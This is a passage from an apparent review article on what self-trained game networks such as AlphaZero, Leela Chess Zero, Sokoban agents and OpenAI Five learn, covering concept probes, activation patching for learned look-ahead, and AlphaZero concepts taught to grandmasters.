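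Most of the narrowing happened quickly. The probabilities of White's opening moves stayed roughly even for the first 25,000 steps, and then 1. e4 became established within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the policy's total probability for Black's four most popular replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. Many concepts became readable around the same time. Material gained most of its importance in the value output slightly earlier, between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues propose that the network must learn "enough" about piece value before a good opening move gives it a real advantage over a bad one. They compare the jump to the sudden shifts that other researchers had seen in language models learning to continue repeated patterns.

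The runs did not all converge on the same moves. The Ruy Lopez is a classic opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's two main replies, which many players today consider equally good, are to move the a-pawn one square (3...a6) or to bring out a knight (3...Nf6, the Berlin defence). The table gives the policy's probabilities after a million steps in four runs.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
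|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Each network strongly prefers one of two moves that are about equally good, possibly because of how AlphaZero trains. When the policy favours a move, the search visits it more often, and the visit counts become the policy's next target, so a small early preference can reinforce itself. One of the runs that preferred the Berlin defence adopted it after about 100,000 steps. Human players long thought it slightly worse than 3...a6, until Vladimir Kramnik championed it at the highest level.

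Different training runs learned similar concepts in a similar order, but they differed where the game had two good options, which suggests that the choice between such options depends on chance.

### A former world champion's view of the checkpoints

Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, is a co-author of the study. McGrath and colleagues had checkpoints from a single run play each other and gave him 100 games from each pairing. He wrote down his assessments before he saw any of the other results, so the probe scores could not have influenced him.

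He thought the checkpoint at 16,000 steps had only a crude sense of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp of it. The later checkpoint won all 100 games between them. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main difference in king safety. The earlier version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's, and it won only 1 game in 100, with 20 draws. At 128,000 steps, the network was better at judging which attacks would succeed. It could accept a sacrifice, defend accurately and win with the extra material. The published score for this last pairing is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games, so at least one number is probably a misprint.

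The value output also comes to reflect material first and king safety later. The agreement between two very different methods makes this order more credible, although a chess expert would probably expect weak players to fail in this order anyway.

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before positional play, which depends on slower, long-term advantages. McGrath and colleagues offer an explanation. While the policy still spreads its probability widely, the search has to cover many moves and cannot go deep, and positional advantages take many moves to pay off. They tested the idea by having checkpoints play 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones, and expressing the difference in strength on the Elo scale, which chess uses for ratings:

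| Pairing | Elo gain, tactical openings | Elo gain, positional openings |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 steps against 32,000 | 365 | 343 |
| 128,000 steps against 64,000 | 152 | 123 |

They call the difference marginal and the evidence circumstantial, and even that may overstate it. If positional skill developed later than tactical skill, positional gains should have started to catch up in the second pairing, but tactical gains were still larger. Quiet openings also lead to more draws, which makes any gain in strength look smaller.

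### Patterns that nobody defined in advance

Probes can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also broke the activations down without using any chess concepts, by a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. After each block, every square of the board has 256 activations, none of them negative. The method approximates each set of 256 as a mixture of 36 fixed patterns, or factors:

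$$\mathbf{Z} \approx \boldsymbol{\Omega}\mathbf{F}$$

$\mathbf{Z}$ is the 64 × 256 table of activations for a position, $\mathbf{F}$ holds the 36 factors, and $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$ records how much of each factor every square contains. Fitting the factors on 10,000 positions gave 36 for each of the 20 blocks, or 720 in total. The researchers could then colour a chessboard to show where each factor was strong, and try to work out what it meant.

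Some factors have a clear meaning. One in the first block marks squares that a piece can reach along a diagonal, up to three squares away in one direction, and later blocks extend the range. This matches the gradual rise in the probe scores for threats. A factor in block 3 seems to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Another marks good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen. Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. The researchers say that no interpretation of this kind is definitive until it has been tested quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

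They also measured how strongly individual activations vary with the presence of each piece on each square, over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation for the square e4 responds to a pair of opposing pawns in the centre in every block from 1 to 20, so the network carries that information through unchanged. Another responds in block 1 to an enemy bishop and, by block 20, to a knight that attacks e4.

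A first-block activation for e4 shows how misleading such correlations can be. It responds to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. It also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8, although the convolution that computes it does not cover those squares. The correlation arises because this arrangement of pieces occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks have not yet moved.

### How much human knowledge self-play rediscovered

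The evidence that self-play rediscovered human chess knowledge is strong for material, checks and captures. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, and the controls rule out the raw input and the untrained network as the source. The piece values emerge from the value output without Stockfish's formulas. These concepts also follow fairly directly from the rules, so any strong player would need something like them.

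The results are more mixed for concepts that involve judgement. An $r^2$ of 0.75 for the total score leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, and the agreement on threats declines as the network gets stronger. McGrath and colleagues point out that Stockfish's formulas are an arbitrary standard that no grandmaster's assessment would match exactly. They also say that no particular score marks a concept as present.

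The probes measure only correlation, so they also don't show whether the network uses these concepts. The value regression is somewhat better evidence of use because it predicts the network's actual output, but it too would pick up anything that usually accompanies a concept such as king safety.

The positions came from human games, which contain the kinds of structures that human concepts describe. Concepts that occur together in those games may not occur together in the positions AlphaZero reaches in self-play. Using one fixed set of positions made the checkpoints comparable, but it doesn't show how well the probes would work on self-play positions.

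People also chose the list of concepts. Most scores stop rising halfway through the network, so the list probably reveals little about the other half. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* makes a similar objection to studying the program through human ideas, and searches instead for concepts that people do not yet have. The probing study suggests that much of what people know about chess can be read from AlphaZero's network, but the probes could not determine how much of the network's content people already know.

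### Stockfish's own network

Since 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions mainly with a neural network instead of a hand-written formula. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed this network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. It is small and shallow, so that the search can run it on huge numbers of positions, and it outputs only an evaluation, with no policy. Its developers train networks of this type on positions that chess engines have already scored, rather than from scratch through self-play. Some of those scores go back to engines with hand-written formulas, so human concepts could have reached the network through its training data. Finding them there is therefore weaker evidence of rediscovery than finding them in AlphaZero.

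Pálsson and Björnsson used 100,000 positions from games by Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, and compared Stockfish 14.1's network with its older formula. The network's piece values are close to the textbook ones. For the broader concepts, they calculated Shapley values, which measure how much a concept adds to the prediction of the evaluation, averaged over all the combinations of other concepts to which it could be added:

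| Concept | Contribution to the network's evaluation | Contribution to the old formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

According to the study's text, all the concepts together explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. However, the Shapley values in the full table add up to about 0.75, and they should add up to the total explained, so the exact figure is uncertain. On either figure, the network departs substantially from the formula.

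The most striking case is king safety. The formula's version of it contributes little to the network's evaluation, although the network clearly evaluates attacks on the king. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two disagreed about which side was clearly ahead. The formula often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation of the attack was more realistic. They suspect that the network measures king safety better. This supports the caution that a low probe score for a human formula can mean that the network handles the concept differently.

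Stockfish's network could also detect forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without search. Pálsson and Björnsson take this as evidence against tying such abilities in AlphaZero to its policy, since Stockfish's network has no policy. That seems right, but search may still have contributed. If the training scores came from engines that looked ahead, the network could learn to anticipate tactics from them, much as AlphaZero's policy does from search probabilities.

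### Agents that play capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a DeepMind video game experiment in which the agents learned in a way closer to AlphaZero's. Two teams in a modified version of Quake III Arena try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, on a map that changes with every game. The agents started from random weights, saw only the pixels and their game points, and used no human examples or tree search. They trained in a population of 30 that played with and against one another, instead of each playing against itself. The points came from events such as capturing a flag, and an evolutionary procedure adjusted how much reward each agent received for each event. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

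The researchers took 200 yes/no facts about the game from the game engine, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and trained probes to read them from the agents' activations. The engine supplies the true answers, so no one has to choose a definition, as they would for king safety. The probes could read a wide range of facts. For whether both flags were loose on the map, they scored 91% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, compared with 70% for probes on agents trained by ordinary self-play. The agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. They learned later about tagging opponents (which sends them back to their base) and about their teammate's situation.

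The agent's representation of whether its teammate was carrying the flag also changed during training. After 45,000 games it was spread over many activations, but by about 200,000 games a single unit was active if and only if the teammate had the flag. This shows that concepts can emerge in reinforcement learning without a board, search or exact rules, although the agents could already learn from the game points that flags mattered. As with AlphaZero, the probes show what the agents encode, but not whether they use it.

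Following a teammate became one of the agents' most common behaviours about midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more frequent towards the end. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Capture the Flag* that following became less common as the agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way.

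## Look-ahead computed inside the network

Look-ahead means working out the consequences of future moves before choosing a move. AlphaZero's tree search does this outside the network, on a simulated board, and a programmer can inspect every continuation it examines. The network turns a position into move probabilities in a single pass, and it might do so by recognising patterns rather than looking ahead. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once often wins one of them, so a network could learn to favour such moves without computing the opponent's reply. McGrath and colleagues' probe for mate threats gave some evidence that AlphaZero's network computes at least one move ahead, but the probe could not show that the network uses that information.

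The case that a network looks ahead internally would be stronger if researchers could read specific future moves from its activations, and if changing those activations changed the move it chooses now. Several groups have looked for both results, first in a chess network and then in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A chess network with separate activations for each square

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. They removed the search and took each move from a single pass through the network. A slightly smaller Leela network that plays this way on the chess site Lichess has reached ratings above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

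This network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Each of the 64 squares has its own set of 768 activations, which 15 layers update in turn. Squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer. Each head computes a 64×64 table of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square. At the end, the policy scores a move using only the activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves might also be stored on the squares those moves involve, which gave them specific squares to examine.

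They needed positions in which look-ahead would matter, so they started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each puzzle has one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. A move here is one turn by one player, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

- A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less.
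- The full network, with 109 million weights, gave each of them at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained after the selection. The results therefore apply to hard positions that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, usually to capture the piece there.

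### One puzzle, step by step

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The experiment on this position, a method known as activation patching, goes as follows:

1. A program makes a few hundred slightly altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It keeps alterations that push the full network's probability for the knight move below 10% while hardly affecting the small network. In this puzzle the chosen alteration is on h6, on the same file as the rook's destination.
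2. The researchers run the network on the altered board and record its activations.
3. They run it again on the original board. After one layer, they replace the activations of a single square with the recorded ones and let the remaining layers continue.
4. They measure how much the probability of the knight move falls, and repeat the procedure for other squares and layers.

In an early layer, replacing the activations on h6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the two boards differ only there. In a late layer, the largest effect comes from g6, where the knight is about to land. In the middle layers, it comes from h4, where no piece moves on this turn but the rook will land two moves later.

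The pattern holds across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measure the change in log odds, which for a probability $p$ is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Replacing the activations on the third move's destination square after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues found much the same pattern when they measured the value output instead of the policy.

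### How the future move affects the present one

The information on h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the policy's score for the knight move. Attention head 12 in layer 12 often moves it there. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 weights was the one that moves information from the third move's destination square to the first move's.

Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The intervention is precise, since the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for a position. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, which means that in those the network either has other routes for the information or depends on it less.

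A different experiment tested whether the network computes what the future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue past the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from passing on information from its destination square. If the third move were a rook move to h4, for example, the rook heads could not pass on information from h4, except to the square the rook came from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The network's present choice thus depends on information about what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

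The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move. Unlike the probes for AlphaZero's concepts, it does not take a weighted sum of all the activations. It compares two squares at a time, as an attention head does:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ is the first move's destination, $t_3$ is the third move's, and $\mathbf{h}_y$ holds the activations of square $y$. The tables $U$ and $V$ each reduce a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two sets number by number, adds up the products, and converts the totals for all 64 squares into probabilities. After layer 12, it predicted the third move's destination correctly in 92% of puzzles, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The choice of puzzles made prediction easier, because each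 has a nearly forced line that the network is known to solve. A probe could hardly do as well in a quiet position with several reasonable continuations.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play for three moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted later moves less accurately. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still higher than for a network with random weights, and Cruz takes this to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

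The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz labels a puzzle by the squares on which its moves land, with a new digit for each new square. In a puzzle labelled 112, the opponent replies on the square of the first move and the player's next move lands elsewhere. The following table shows how much the choice of the first move depended on the activations of the fifth move's destination:

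| Label | Moves three to five | Effect of replacing the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent replies on the third move's square, and the fifth move lands elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The fifth move lands on the square of the opponent's fourth move | Barely any |

The third move shows the same ordering, so Cruz suggests that the network handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, which would be a sign of a general procedure. Other results, however, suggest a collection of special cases. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most for the 112 puzzles, different heads matter when all three moves land on one square, and no single head has a strong effect in the 122 and 123 puzzles.

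Cruz also tested 609 puzzles that offer an alternative line of play. Altering the activations on the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it represents more than one continuation. Activations on the opponent's squares had no significant direct effect, even though probes could find the opponent's moves. Jenner and colleagues saw the same for the second move, which is the opponent's reply. They were unsure why, but mention that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles.

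### Did Leela's network learn from scratch?

The "Zero" in Leela Chess Zero means that developers add no human knowledge beyond the rules of the game, according to the project's documentation. In the project's official runs, each new network generates the next self-play games, much as in AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues state that the network they studied, T82-768x15x24h, instead learned by supervised learning, with much the same targets as AlphaZero's, from games that an earlier Leela network had produced with tree search.

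It learned to copy a stronger system, which combined an earlier network with search. It therefore did not learn from scratch in the sense used here, which means reinforcement learning from random weights. If the project's account is right, the data included no human games, so the look-ahead did not come from human examples either. A run can also build on an earlier one. The project's self-play run T80, for example, began in 2022 from a network already trained on the previous run's data.

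The result is best read as evidence of what a network can learn when its training target comes from a search. AlphaZero could therefore plausibly have a similar mechanism, but it had to improve its search and network together, starting from random play. Unlike AlphaZero's input, Leela's also lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. This probably makes it easier for the network to develop attention heads that follow the moves of rooks and knights.

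### When the network finds the right move and then drops it

A mechanism can compute a good answer without determining the network's output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading out a move after every layer of the same Leela network. For each readout, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy output. This method adapts the "logit lens", which reads intermediate predictions from language models.

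The policies from different depths then played a tournament against one another:

| Policy read out after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Half of the total rating gain comes after layer 12, whose head 12 passes information from the future move to the present one. This fits the look-ahead experiments, but the last layers also do other work. The policy output was trained to read only the final layer, so the low ratings at early depths may partly reflect how poorly it matches the earlier layers.

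The preferred moves change from layer to layer in kind as well as quality. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the earliest read-outs favour queen moves, later ones favour captures, and by layer 9 they favour checks. The top move is a quiet rook move at layer 12 and the winning knight sacrifice in the final output. Across 10,000 ordinary game positions, the ranking of moves had little in common with the final ranking until around layer 12.

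Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ended in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, the network preferred a quiet move. According to Leela's documentation, the engine misses tactics that are fairly shallow for an engine of its strength.

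Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether failed look-ahead explained the forgetting. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and setting the same weight in layer 12 to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, against 90% of solved ones. The mechanism therefore seems to work in many of these positions, although the lower probe scores mean it could work somewhat less well than in solved puzzles.

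### What overrides the look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned prior towards safe moves, meaning a general tendency that helps in most training positions. To measure it, they calculated how much each legal move changed one of Stockfish 8's concepts, such as king safety, and averaged the changes, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The intermediate layers favoured moves that create threats, while the last layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

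They then used ordinary positions to find the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations after layer 13 the opposite way. At the best setting, the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and shifts in random directions had much less effect.

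This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that the intervention simply uncovers answers the network had already found, because the intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles tend to be aggressive, so pushing the network towards aggressive moves will sometimes find them without look-ahead.

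Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the policy would have learned from them. The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits and visited it most in 99.4% of cases, so the training target did not cause the forgetting. They infer that such positions almost never came up in training, so the policy carried over a tendency that suits ordinary games. The final layer does help in general, adding about 600 Elo points, as the table shows. With enough search, Leela recovers the forgotten solutions, but it needs more simulations than it would with a policy read out one layer earlier.

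### Sokoban agents without a search

Leela's policy learned by imitating a search. Agents trained to play Sokoban are a test of whether look-ahead can develop without one. In this game, a worker pushes boxes onto target squares in a warehouse. The worker cannot pull, so pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target makes the level impossible to finish. The standard levels are 10×10 grids with four boxes and four targets.

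*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced the agent that later studies examined. The agent is "model-free", meaning that it has no model of the game in which to try out moves. Guez and colleagues used a general type of network with no built-in planning algorithm, hoping that it would learn to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning.

The network has three convolutional layers with a memory, so activations from one move are still available at the next. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. As in AlphaZero's network, a convolution reaches only nearby squares, so repeating the layers lets information spread farther before the agent acts.

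*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) studies a close copy of an earlier Sokoban-playing network. It measures a "planning effect", which is how many more levels the agent solves when given eight extra steps of computation before its first move. The board does not change during those steps, so any benefit has to come from further computation on the same position. The effect appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, probably because the agent learned to solve the medium levels without extra time. The trained agent also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it has to commit to pushing a box.

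### How the Sokoban agent forms and revises a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first probed the agent for concepts a planner would need, then watched its plans form, and finally intervened on them. For each square, their probes predict whether the agent will step onto it later and from which direction, and whether a box will leave it and in which direction. Together, these predictions show a route on the board that the agent has not yet taken, and the researchers can track how it changes from tick to tick.

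The routes grow in segments that extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they join. Bush and colleagues compare this with bidirectional search, a standard method that finds a path by working from the start and the goal at once. The network began to form such plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computation.

Bush and colleagues used interventions to test whether the agent follows the route or only encodes it. They used the directions from their probes to write a different route into the activations, such as a longer one where a short one was available. The agent's moves changed accordingly. The results on capture-the-flag agents, by contrast, came only from probes.

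*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study by Taufeeque and colleagues, describes the mechanism in more detail. Certain channels of the memory represent the directions a box can move, with one number per square in each channel. A high number on a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The convolution weights between these channels copy a high number to the next square in that direction, so they contain part of what the agent has learned about the effects of a push.

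The same weights also revise a plan. When a route runs into an obstacle, the numbers there turn negative, and the convolution carries the negative values back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps, and another route can replace it. In a conventional program, this would be called backtracking. Because the agent's training rewarded only results, this is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce look-ahead without a search to copy.

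### Objectives in OpenAI Five

The evidence from larger games is thinner. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a single training run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. When OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting those its opponents abandoned.

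Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained a model to predict OpenAI Five's later objectives from its activations. They report signs of subgoals minutes before the agent carried them out, and they examined the predictions during its games against OG, then the world champions. The game involves thousands of actions, so this horizon is much longer than Leela's seven moves.

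The finding is also weaker evidence of planning. Raiman and colleagues predicted the agent's objectives from its activations but, unlike Bush and colleagues, did not show that changing a predicted objective changes what the agent does. Such predictions could succeed even if the agent had no plan. If a team is winning the fight on one side of the map, it will probably attack the buildings there next, and activations that describe the current fight may be enough to predict that.

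### Planner, or heuristics of limited depth?

A sceptic could accept every measurement above and still object to calling Leela a "planner". Its look-ahead fades by the seventh move, works better for some patterns of captures than others, and is overridden by a general preference for safety in thousands of puzzles. A large collection of rules for common tactical patterns, each covering a few moves, could behave the same way.

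Limited depth doesn't rule out look-ahead, since human players and a tree search with 800 simulations also look only so far ahead. The more important question is whether the network works out the consequences of moves in positions it has not met, or matches the position to a stored pattern that covers several moves. The chess experiments tried to distinguish these possibilities by using alterations that hardly affect a small network. However, the full network has about 280 times as many weights, so it could store many patterns that are too subtle for the small one. Stored patterns are a less natural explanation for the result of blocking the rook and knight heads, because that experiment interfered with what a particular piece could do from a particular future square.

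The Sokoban evidence is stronger on this point. The agent does better when given extra time on an unchanged board. This alone would not prove planning, because heuristics that need many ticks to settle would also improve with more time. But the study of path channels traces how the agent's weights extend a route and abandon one that is blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the trained network could be extended to much larger levels than those it trained on, which memorised solutions would not allow.

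Even in Sokoban, the network's design helped reinforcement learning. A network with one set of activations per square, run repeatedly, is well suited to spreading a route across a grid. Saying that "reinforcement learning produced a planner" leaves out this contribution, and for Leela it also leaves out the tree search that supplied the training target. But nobody wrote the Sokoban network's procedure for extending and abandoning routes, and the rewards were enough for it to develop.

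In chess, Leela may rely on both planning and heuristics. The forgotten puzzles indicate that look-ahead and general preferences both contribute to its output, and that either can prevail. Jenner and colleagues regard the lack of an exact description of Leela's algorithm as a main limitation of their work. It will be hard to tell how much of the network's strength comes from look-ahead and how much from heuristics until someone can trace a chess line through the weights as closely as a Sokoban route.

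## Where self-taught knowledge departs from human knowledge

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network for concepts that people had already defined, so they missed ideas no player has had and found out little about what players know but the network has not learned. Researchers have since found both kinds of gap in programs trained by self-play. AlphaZero makes chess plans that world champions overlook, and superhuman Go programs lose large groups of stones in a way that amateurs easily learn to avoid.

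### Extracting a concept without a definition

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas that were new to people. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in March 2025. Like a linear probe, their method looks for a vector, or list of weights, to apply to a layer's activations. A probe needs positions that someone has labelled, however, and nobody can label positions for a concept that nobody knows. Schut and colleagues took their labels from the tree search instead. If AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another, something about the positions in the preferred line must be better, and the method looks for a vector that captures it:

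1. Choose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagree about the best move. Whatever the stronger version knows about these positions, it probably learned late.
2. Run the search. Take the line of play it chose and a line it rejected, and skip the pair if their values and visit counts are similar, because the choice may have been arbitrary.
3. Run the network on every position in both lines and record the activations at one layer.
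4. Find the vector with the smallest total weight whose weighted sum is higher along the chosen line than along the rejected one.

In symbols, the last step is

$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and rejected lines, respectively, and $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the probes' sparsity penalty. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs some positive margin between the two sides. If the plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

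Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) in the rejected one, and a vector had to score the chosen line at least 1 higher. The vector with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 0, −1/3), meaning "keep the third number low". That vector fails on a second pair, (3, 1, 1) against (2, 1, 0.5), and the smallest one that works for both pairs is (1, 0, 0), meaning "make the first number high". A single pair fits many explanations, most of them accidental, so Schut and colleagues compare the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different depths.

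Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing rank, the number of independent directions needed to build a set of activations. They ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. At layer 19, the last in the body of the network, the activations had a rank of 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, in the policy part, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the researchers argue that the difference does not come from AlphaZero's games containing more varied positions. This argument is only partly convincing, because the rank of the input reflects which pieces stand on which squares and could easily miss variety in how the pieces combine.

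### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

Most vectors found this way are useless because they fit only a single position or represent familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages.

They first tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept. For each vector they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates the line AlphaZero chose from one it rejected. For the student, they used the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final network's top move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to match the final network's policy and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

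Students learned the surviving concepts efficiently. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they agreed with the final network on unseen prototypes at a level that self-play would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may just be instructive positions, each with a clear plan. The test is therefore good evidence that training on the prototypes is useful, but weaker evidence that each set teaches one distinct idea.

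The second stage measured novelty. From the activations of each collection of games, Schut and colleagues computed a set of basis vectors, the main directions along which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first $k$ human directions and from the first $k$ AlphaZero directions:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

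If the human directions left an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's left 0.3, the novelty score would be 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of a thousand candidates would have passed both stages.

The score compares games, so it doesn't directly measure what players know. Grandmasters could know a plan well but rarely use it because it is risky or tiring to play. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's own lines of play, which probably gives its directions an advantage. How very strong players responded to the positions is better evidence of novelty.

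### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. The study had three phases. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two received the same set. In the first phase they solved puzzles without help. In the second they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concept was. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

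| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The article gives the last change as 6 points, which does not match its own counts.) Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3, and got worse on 2.

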